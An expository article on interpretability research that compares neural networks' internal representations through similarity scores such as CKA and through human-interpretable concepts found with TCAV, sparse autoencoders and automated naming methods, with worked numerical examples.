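# Comparing what neural networks encode by means of human-interpretable concepts

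## What is a representation, and what does a similarity score leave out?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Two networks can therefore reach the same accuracy with quite different intermediate numbers. Concept-based comparison methods identify how the networks differ by breaking these numbers into parts that people can recognise, such as "stripes", and checking which parts both networks have. These methods grew out of the older, still common practice of summarising how similar two networks are in a single score.

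### From an image to an activation matrix

A network receives a small picture of a striped red circle as a grid of pixel values, which successive layers transform. Suppose a late layer has only two units, or neurons, one distinguishing red from blue and the other circle from square, and that both produce +1 for this picture, marking it as red and a circle. These two numbers are the layer's activation for the picture. (Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely has such a simple meaning.) Stacking the activations for n pictures as rows gives the activation matrix, with one column for each neuron. The layer's representation is the resulting arrangement of pictures as points in space, where pictures with similar activations lie close together.

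Researchers often split a network at such a layer. The part up to the split is the encoder, and its output for one input is that input's embedding. The part after the split is the head, which turns the embedding into a decision. A head that decides whether the input is red from the two numbers above needs only the sign of the first.

The phrase "shared representation" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that several systems use the same encoder, and therefore the same computation, with a separate head for each system. It can also mean that separately trained encoders arrange their inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the first does not imply the second: the industry's growing reliance on a few pretrained encoders leaves open whether different encoders arrive at the same arrangement. Similarity between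 separately trained encoders has to be measured, whereas reuse of an encoder is known from how the systems were built. From here on, the phrase has the second meaning.

### One number for two networks

The neurons of two networks have no common numbering, and the layers may differ in width, so there is no obvious way to compare the matrices column by column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared the inputs instead. For each network they take the inner product of every pair of activations, which is large when the two point the same way. This gives a table of which inputs the network treats as alike, and the two tables have the same size however wide the layers are. Their score for the match between the tables is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). With X and Y as the two networks' activation matrices for the same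 inputs, and with each column's mean subtracted,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of YᵀX record how far each neuron of one network varies together with each neuron of the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly does not change CKA, but stretching it in a single direction does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this behavior. They proved that a score that ignores every invertible linear change, as the older canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does, cannot tell apart two representations whose activation matrices both have rank equal to the number of inputs, and wide layers easily reach that rank.

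Four images are enough to show what the score leaves out.

| Image | Colour | Shape | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped red circle | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Plain red square | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain blue circle | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Striped blue square | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Model A encodes colour and shape, model B encodes colour and stripes, and model C encodes shape and stripes. Every column already has mean zero, and any two different columns have inner product zero. For A and B, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is therefore the inner product of colour with itself, which is 4, so the numerator of CKA is 4² = 16. XᵀX and YᵀY each have two 4s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm √32 and the denominator is 32. This gives a CKA of 0.5. The calculation for A and C is the same with shape in place of colour, so CKA is 0.5 whether the shared concept is colour or shape.

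Accuracy doesn't distinguish C from A and B here either. A head on A or B can use the colour number to classify an image as red or blue. C has no colour number, but in these four images the red ones happen to be those whose shape and stripes numbers have the same sign, so a head that multiplies C's two numbers is also right every time. That head would fail on a fifth image, a plain red circle, because the product is −1 and the head would output "blue".

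The score also depends on how strongly a network encodes a feature, which may have little to do with how the network uses it. Suppose A and B encode colour as +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1. Their heads can divide by three, so no decision changes, yet CKA between A and B rises to 0.99 while CKA between A and C drops to 0.08. Real networks also encode some features more strongly than others. In an experiment in *Representation biases* (2025), a small network learned to classify inputs by an easy feature and, separately, by a hard one. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the last layer before the outputs and the hard one for about 5%, although the network had to give an answer on each. Comparisons that weight features by variance may therefore under- or overestimate how similar two networks' computations are, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity,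 learning order, position, and more* (2024) had already noted.

A single outlying input can distort a similarity score even more. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving one input's activation in one of two identical representations can push their CKA almost to zero, while the classes stay as separable as before. It also describes a benchmark of more than 20 similarity scores in which none was consistently best at tracking differences in the models' outputs.

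### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Mostly specialists used such scores until Huh and colleagues used them to support a much broader claim. They hypothesize that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's cave. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks recover the world that casts them.

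Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also derive convergence for an idealised case in which a learner is trained to tell observations that occur together from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, the inner product of its representations of two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, that quantity is the same for images and texts, so a learner trained on images and one trained on texts end up with the same table of similarities. This condition is strong, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, because a caption leaves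 out most of what is in a picture.

Huh and colleagues based their evidence on mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all inputs. On the four images, with k = 2, this measure also gives 0.5 for A and B and 0.5 for A and C. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and found that better language models agreed more with the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. They chose neighbours partly because they had found only a very weak trend with CKA.

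### The 2026 re-examinations

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how high similarity scores would be by chance. If we shuffle B's rows in the four-image example, so that its activations belong to the wrong images, its CKA with A is 1 for a third of the shuffles and 0.5 for the rest. The average is two thirds, so the correct pairing, which scores 0.5, is below chance. Gröger and colleagues show that in real networks the chance level of CKA grows roughly with the width of the layer divided by the number of inputs, so wider models get higher scores even when their representations are no more alike. Depth also raises the chance level, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

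They correct for this by shuffling the pairing many times, recomputing the same best-match score each time, and taking a high quantile of the results (such as the 95th percentile) as the new zero. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, this correction cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the convergence is local, meaning that models come to agree on which inputs are near which, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

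In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's nearest neighbours depend on the size of the pool. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles in the set. Among millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their lists of neighbours differ. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the overlap at k = 10 between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools. When k was instead set to one hundredth of the pool's size, the agreement between vision and language models held steady. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the same proportion, so they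 interpret the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found as coarse.

They also tested the trend on 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the original models predicted the alignment of recent, stronger models less accurately than those models' own average would have. On two measures closer to plain language modelling, the trend partly continued. In a further experiment, which used ImageNet photographs with long machine-written captions, the result depended heavily on the choice of score. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the few largest directions of variation, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models. Measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation of all pairwise distances, it was 51–58%. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words.

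The newest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), disagrees with parts of both. A larger pool at fixed k tests finer distinctions, so the fall in overlap is at least partly a change of scale. The paper's measurements, on up to 16,384 images, suggest that the fall is still informative. By the median slopes it reports, each doubling of the pool reduces overlap by about a third for a vision–language pair and about 14% for a pair of vision models, but hardly at all for language models that differ only in their random starting point. Koepke and colleagues' main finding, that vision and language models organise things differently at a fine grain, seems to hold up well.

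The finding that the CKA trend vanishes after calibration is more doubtful. Shi and colleagues traced it to calibrating a maximum over layers, because the chance level of that maximum follows the layer with the highest effective dimension and can outgrow the score itself. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, and kept the original preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four model families they tried. However, the LLaMA-1 result rests on only three sizes, too few for significance, and a different way of normalising the activations reversed the trend in another family. Whether representations converge globally is therefore still open, while the evidence for coarse agreement about neighbours is much stronger.

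### What a comparison by concepts adds

Even if everyone agreed on one similarity score, it would not show whether a vision model and a language model agree about cars because both encode the make, the setting, or something else that merely correlates with cars in the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that without a criterion for what a representation is about, a spurious correlation can be mistaken for a shared picture of the world. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) raises the practical version of the objection, that scores such as CCA and CKA do not identify which features two systems share.

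A concept, in this field, is a pattern in activations that people can recognise across many inputs. Comparing the four-image models by concepts would show that A and B share colour, while only A has shape and only B has stripes. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes a comparison of this kind between two copies of a standard image network. Both were trained on photographs of birds, some with a small pink square pasted in. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of a single species, the common eider, so it helped to identify that species. In the second network's data, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. Kondapaneni and colleagues then extracted concepts from the first network and tried to predict, from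 the second network's activations, how strongly each concept was present in each image patch. For the concept that responded to the pink square, the predictions had a correlation of about zero with the true values, while two other concepts were found to be highly similar.

In that experiment, they had planted the difference and knew what to look for. With ordinary networks, nobody knows the concepts beforehand, so an extraction method has to find them from the activation matrix. The extracted concepts reconstruct that matrix only approximately. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that the reconstruction error varies from model to model and may account for some of the differences in similarity they report.

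## How are concepts found in a network's activations?

Someone who suspects that a network relies on stripes can collect pictures of striped things and check whether the network's activations for them differ from those for other pictures. When researchers have no particular concept to test, they have to use an algorithm to split the activation matrix into recurring parts, then work out what the parts mean. Both methods assume that a concept takes a certain shape in activation space, such as a direction or a region, and that assumption partly determines which concepts two networks appear to share.

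### Concepts that people supply

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether an image classifier's output "zebra" depends on stripes, an analyst collects striped pictures and random ones, and records the network's activations for both at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

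The head turns an activation a into a score h(a) for "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(a) · v

which is how fast the score rises as the activation moves a tiny step along v. If h(a) were 2a₁ − a₂ and v were (0.6, 0.8), S would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a concept that barely raises h for every zebra picture gets the same 1.0 as one that raises it strongly. With a linear head, as in this example, S is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

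Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures. They use a t-test to check whether the TCAV scores differ from 0.5 on average, and discard concepts that fail. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test removed it. The test guards against an unlucky choice of random pictures, but it can't detect a flaw in the concept pictures, such as most of the striped things also being animals.

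Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The share of correct captions differed between the networks' training sets. The researchers used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the image. All four networks relied mainly on the image for cabs but differed in how much they relied on it for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

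TCAV suits comparisons between models because the same pictures define the concept in both. Each network gets its own vector, so the layers can have different widths. However, analysts only learn about the concepts they think to test. In the bird experiment of Kondapaneni and colleagues, TCAV would have revealed the first network's reliance on the pink square only if the analyst had already suspected it.

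### Concepts without a single direction

A flat boundary can also miss a concept that the analyst has thought of. In the four-image example, model A encodes only colour and shape. The striped images lie at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and the plain ones at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so no straight line separates striped from plain. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a more natural case. A classifier of tigers, lions, cows and zebras needs to separate the four animals, but its training doesn't require a single plane to separate the striped tigers and zebras from the lions and cows.

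Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They take an activation's average similarity to the examples that have the concept and subtract its average similarity to those that lack it. Similarity can be any function that decreases with the distance d between two activations, such as exp(−d²). With this function, the two averages for the striped red circle in model A are about 0.50 and 0.02, so the difference is 0.48. For the plain red square it is −0.48. The region where the difference is positive therefore has two separate pieces, each containing one of the striped images. In practice, they fit a support vector classifier, which draws a similar curved boundary but needs to store only some of the examples.

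The region classifies all four images correctly, but that doesn't show that model A encodes stripes. The plain red circle that misled the head on model C would also mislead the region, because A gives it the same activations as the striped one. A curved boundary can find a concept that a flat one misses, but it can also make a model appear to encode a concept that merely coincides with a combination of others. Testing on new images helps only if some of them contain the combination without the concept, or the reverse.

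On networks that classify digits, heartbeats and birds, the curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than flat ones on unseen examples, especially in the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the two methods' class scores. Their score is the fraction of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. Its correlation with the fraction of examples that people had marked as showing the concept was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three data sets, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison is not quite fair to TCAV, because the region score estimates how common a concept is in a class, which is also what the human annotations record. TCAV measures how the head responds to the concept, and the head may not use stripes even if every zebra picture contains them.

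Regions have an advantage for comparing models. If they are found using a similarity measure that depends only on distance, two networks whose representations of the same inputs are the same distances apart will have the same regions, even when one representation is a rotated copy of the other.

### Factorising the activation matrix

Finding concepts without examples usually begins with an approximate factorisation of the activation matrix A,

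A ≈ UW

where W is the dictionary, with one row, a concept vector, for each of r concepts. U holds the concept coefficients, which say how strongly each concept is present in each input. Each activation is thus approximately a weighted sum of concept vectors, and the algorithm chooses U and W to make the squared error ‖A − UW‖² small.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies this to one class of images at a time. It starts from the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It cuts these images into crops, resizes the crops and computes an activation for each. It then factorises the activation matrix, allowing no negative entries in U or W. Concepts can therefore add to an activation but not cancel each other, which tends to give parts that people find meaningful. For "chain saw",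 the crops with the largest coefficients suggested concepts such as the engine, the blade, a human head and a tree trunk. The next section discusses how reliable such labels are. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves for the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activation.

Late layers tend to merge different concepts of a class. When a concept looked mixed, Fel and colleagues split it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of image crops with the largest coefficients for it and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. To test whether people found the concepts coherent, they showed volunteers five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class. Experts in machine learning picked the odd one out 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With sub-concepts the figures were 75% and 67%, though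 the improvement was statistically significant only for laypeople.

The factorisation is generally not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix M, UW equals (UM)(M⁻¹W), so a different dictionary with different coefficients rebuilds the activations equally well. Requiring non-negative entries rules out most choices of M but usually not all. So when two networks yield different dictionaries, part of the difference may come from the factorisation algorithm.

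### More concepts than neurons

A dictionary in CRAFT has far fewer concepts than the layer has neurons, but there are reasons to think that a layer can hold far more concepts than neurons, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

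The pentagon works because the features are rarely active together. If its five directions have length 1, neighbouring directions have an inner product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the others cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When only one feature is active, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. The network can add a bias of −0.31 and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. If two features that aren't neighbours are active at once, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and both become zero after the bias is added. The inactive feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and stays positive. Storing extra features causes this interference, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats as the distortion that comes with compressing them.

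Spaces with many dimensions have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. In the version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), where all features matter equally, the network may represent every feature, or overlap some and drop others. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks. If it does, a narrow network may lack a concept that a wider one has, or it may have the same concepts with more interference, which makes its concept coefficients harder to read.

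### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few concepts out of a very large number, the dictionary needs more entries than the layer has neurons, and each activation should use only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such a dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder computes one number for each dictionary entry from the activation x, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

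z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z is the list of concept coefficients, the columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts all three sets of weights to minimize the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖². Earlier SAEs also penalized the sum of the coefficients, which pushed useful coefficients towards zero along with useless ones.

The following example uses a layer with three neurons and a dictionary of four entries. Let x = (2, 1.88, 2.34), b = 0 and k = 2, and let the encoder take the inner product of x with each entry. The names are only for illustration.

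| Dictionary entry | Vector | Encoder's number | Kept by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | yes |
| Stripes | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | yes |
| Circle | (0, 1, 0) | 1.88 | no |
| Grass | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.47 | no |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4). The error is (0, 0.08, −0.06), with a squared length of 0.01, compared with about 13 for the activation itself. "Circle" gets a high number mainly because its direction overlaps with that of "stripes", which alone contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to that number. TopK removes this interference, but with k = 2 it would also remove a real circle if the image contained three concepts.

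Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with a dictionary of 16 million entries on activations of the language model GPT-4. Large dictionaries tend to have many dead entries, which never become active. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of entries were dead in their tests. They reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead entries to reconstruct part of the remaining error. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of its computing power. The small part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can therefore matter a great deal, and a concept missing from one model's dictionary may be in that part.

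Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every activation its own entry and rebuild it perfectly using one entry at a time (k = 1), without finding any structure. Even useful dictionaries vary with the random seed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that one measure of agreement between dictionaries trained on the same vision model ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across five types of SAE with about 32 active entries.

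### Is a concept a direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each concept a fixed direction, so only the concept's strength can vary between inputs. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) states it as three conditions: the activations can be reconstructed from a dictionary of directions that has many more entries than the activations have dimensions, the entries are nearly perpendicular, and each activation uses only a few of them.

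Fel and colleagues examined this hypothesis on DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images. It cuts an image into patches and computes an activation of 768 numbers for each. They trained an SAE with 32,000 entries, of which each patch could use about eight, and it captured over 88% of the variance. The entries were farther from perpendicular than random directions would be. Some formed tight clusters, and some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Three entries were active across the whole data set and encoded whether a patch lay at the left, the right or the bottom of the image.

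These findings fit the hypothesis poorly, but they may partly reflect how the dictionary was trained. Fel and colleagues note that minimizing squared error favors SAEs that use more entries where activations vary most. To make the dictionary more stable, they also required each entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which may have made the entries more alike.

Pairs of opposite concepts can mislead comparisons between models. An SAE's coefficients are non-negative, so it uses two entries to represent "whiter" and "blacker" along one direction. A comparison that treats these entries as separate concepts counts one axis twice, and a comparison by angle may class them as unrelated.

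### Or a subspace, or a curve?

Some concepts, such as temperature, have values and not just a strength. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B for days, years, temperatures and colours. The activations for each concept lay on a curve or curved surface, which they call a manifold, with similar values close together. The curves also affect the model's output. Moving an activation smoothly from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the words that depended on the day.

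Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle around the origin. Two coordinates, one horizontal and one vertical, can locate every day, but two dictionary entries with non-negative coefficients can represent only points in the wedge between them. Three entries spaced 120° apart can represent the whole circle, using at most two for any day. Seven entries, one for each day, can represent every day using a single entry. If one network's dictionary contains the three entries and another's contains the seven, matching them entry by entry will find little in common, although the two networks' circles are identical.

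Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. It captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of entries can reconstruct all of it. It shatters the manifold if each entry covers a separate stretch, as with the seven days. It dilutes the manifold, an intermediate case, if many overlapping entries each contribute and no small group can reconstruct the whole. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained over 85% of the variance. Reconstructions of a manifold kept improving well after the number of entries had passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some entries that responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

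The information is still there, but spread over entries that have to be read together. In a test on days, colours and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could regroup the entries by how often they were active together or excluded each other, but not by the angle between their directions. They suggest that manifolds also help explain why SAEs trained on the same model come out differently, since a curve can be divided in many equally good ways.

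*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the dictionary instead, giving each concept a block of several directions. The method keeps the k blocks with the longest coefficient vectors. A block of two directions can represent the circle of days. Its coefficients for a given day are (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the day's position on the circle. The length of this vector indicates that the text mentions a day, and its angle indicates which day.

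On artificial data made by adding up known manifolds, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each manifold's variance and an ordinary TopK SAE about 53%. This shows that the method works when the data has the structure it assumes. The evidence from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is more informative. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because specifying which ones are active takes less information. Choosing 6 of 30 separate entries takes about 19 bits, while choosing 2 of 10 blocks of three takes between 5 and 6. But larger blocks need more bits for their coefficients, which can offset the saving. The shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four directions. Even blocks with room for 16 directions effectively used about three on average.

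In the older image network InceptionV1, researchers had found a family of neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. A single block covered all the angles. On this view, each curve detector captures part of one concept. A comparison that counted the detectors separately would give curves far more weight than a concept that needs only one neuron.

The directions inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them and adjusting the coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A second training run might produce the coefficients (−sin θ, cos θ) for the same circle. Over the seven days, the first coefficients of the two runs then have zero correlation, although the blocks are equivalent. Comparing the lengths of the coefficient vectors avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish a network that arranges the days in order from one that scrambles them.

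### Or a convex region?

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that concepts are convex regions around landmark activations, and that an activation is a sum of points from a few such regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The activation for an image patch showing a rabbit might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" in a region of animals and a point near "left" in a region of positions. The proposal follows from how attention works in transformers, the type of network that includes DINOv2 and Llama. In each layer, several attention heads take weighted averages of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. Each average lies in the convex region that those vectors span, and the layer adds these averages together.

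The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. Straight lines between DINOv2 activations quickly leave the area where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stay inside it. A curved manifold would also explain why the straight lines leave. With about ten landmarks per image, the method rebuilt the image's patches at least as well as the SAE did, but it chose new landmarks for every image, which is presumably easier than rebuilding all images from one dictionary.

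Several researchers, including Thomas Fel, worked on all three papers that argue against single directions, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation. A different group, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, found approximately convex regions for concepts in models of images, audio, text, human activity and medical images (*On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, 2023). Further training on labelled data generally made the regions more convex. This result supports convexity but isn't evidence against directions, because everything on one side of a flat boundary is also a convex region. The result is harder to reconcile with the stripes region in model A, which consists of two pieces with plain images between them.

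If activations are sums of convex regions, the activations of a single layer aren't enough to determine which regions were added. In one dimension, for example, adding any number between 0 and 1 to any number between 0 and 2 gives all the numbers between 0 and 3, but so does adding two numbers between 0 and 1.5. An extraction method that uses only one layer's activations could therefore assign different concepts to two networks with identical activations. Fel and colleagues suggest looking for the missing information in the attention weights and in earlier layers, where the network has not yet added the parts together.

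## How are concepts given names, and how accurate are the names?

Extraction algorithms return numbered concepts, such as entry 1,207 of a dictionary, with a coefficient for each input. Someone then has to work out that entry 1,207 means "stripes". A person can do this by looking at the inputs with the largest coefficients, but dictionaries with thousands of entries are too large to name by hand, so researchers often have a program propose the names. A proposed name is a hypothesis about which inputs activate the entry, and researchers can test it on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

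### Overlap with labelled image regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of single units in image networks. A unit here is a detector that the network applies at every position in an image, producing a map of activations. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

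For each unit, they keep only the positions where its activation is among its highest 0.5% across the whole collection, and scale the map up to the size of the image. This gives a mask M of the pixels where the unit responds strongly. With L as the pixels that carry a concept's label, the match between unit and concept is the intersection over union,

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where |·| counts pixels and the sums run over all images that have labels of the concept's type. Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels in total. If "dog" covers 1,000 pixels, 200 of them inside the mask, the union is 1,200 pixels and the IoU is about 0.17. If "grass" covers 3,000 pixels, 100 of them inside the mask, the IoU is 100/3,300, or about 0.03. The unit gets the name with the highest IoU, here "dog", provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04.

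*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that this threshold is surprisingly low and is not explained. Even so, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The named units that Bau and colleagues display for one layer have IoUs between about 0.09 and 0.29. These values are low partly because of the 0.5% cut. If a fifth of all pixels were grey, a unit that responded only to grey pixels could reach an IoU of at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, so it would get no name. The score therefore depends on both how common a concept is and how well the unit picks it out.

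To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that activated a unit most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They counted only units for which people had agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written names but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

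### Matching activations to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labelled regions by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns pictures and texts into vectors whose inner product is large when the text fits the picture. The method computes this inner product for every picture in a collection and every word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It also records the unit's average activation for each picture. It then names the unit with the word whose inner products across the pictures best match the unit's activations.

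Much depends on the measure of a good match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output neurons of an image classifier, where the correct name is the name of the class. When the method chose among the 1,000 class names, cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers gave the right answer for only 16% of the neurons. A score based on the neuron's top pictures, B, did much better:

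log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

The first term is high if the word t fits the pictures in B, according to CLIP. The second term, whose weight is λ, penalises words such as "animal" that also fit the top pictures of many other neurons. This score was right for 87% of the neurons. A refined version that gives lower-ranked pictures less weight was right for 95%, but the figure dropped to 46% with a different collection of pictures.

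Output neurons are an easy case, since training ties each one to a class that already has a name. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged the description a good match 65.5% of the time on average. The names also draw on CLIP's associations. The method found the right breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds, even with a picture collection that contained no dogs. Relying on CLIP helps when the collection has gaps, but a name can then be more specific than anything in the pictures, and the method may fail on subjects that CLIP handles badly, such as astronomical images.

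### Descriptions written by a model

A list of single words can't express "a dog behind a fence", so one alternative is to generate a description. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains how the method MILAN does this for images. MILAN uses a captioning model to generate descriptions of the regions that activate a unit most, and a language model to lower the scores of descriptions that are common anyway. Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic, such as "vehicles" for a unit for buses.

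For text, researchers can name a dictionary entry by giving a language model the passages that activate it most strongly and asking what they have in common. Because several names often fit these passages, researchers can then test the proposed name by having a language model predict, from the name alone, which new passages will activate the entry.

Suppose an entry is active on exactly the 1,000 images in a collection that show a ball, and most active on the 300 that show tennis. The names "tennis", "ball" and "sport" all fit the nine strongest examples equally well, because all nine show tennis. Choosing between the names requires checking the rest of the collection. A common measure of a name's accuracy is the F1 score, which is twice the number of images that both fit the name and activate the entry, divided by the number that fit the name plus the number that activate the entry.

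| Name | Images that fit the name | Of these, images that activate the entry | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 300 | 300 | 0.46 |
| Ball | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Sport | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 |

Someone who looks only at the top nine would probably choose "tennis", which is too narrow, while a program biased toward general words might output "sport", which is too broad.

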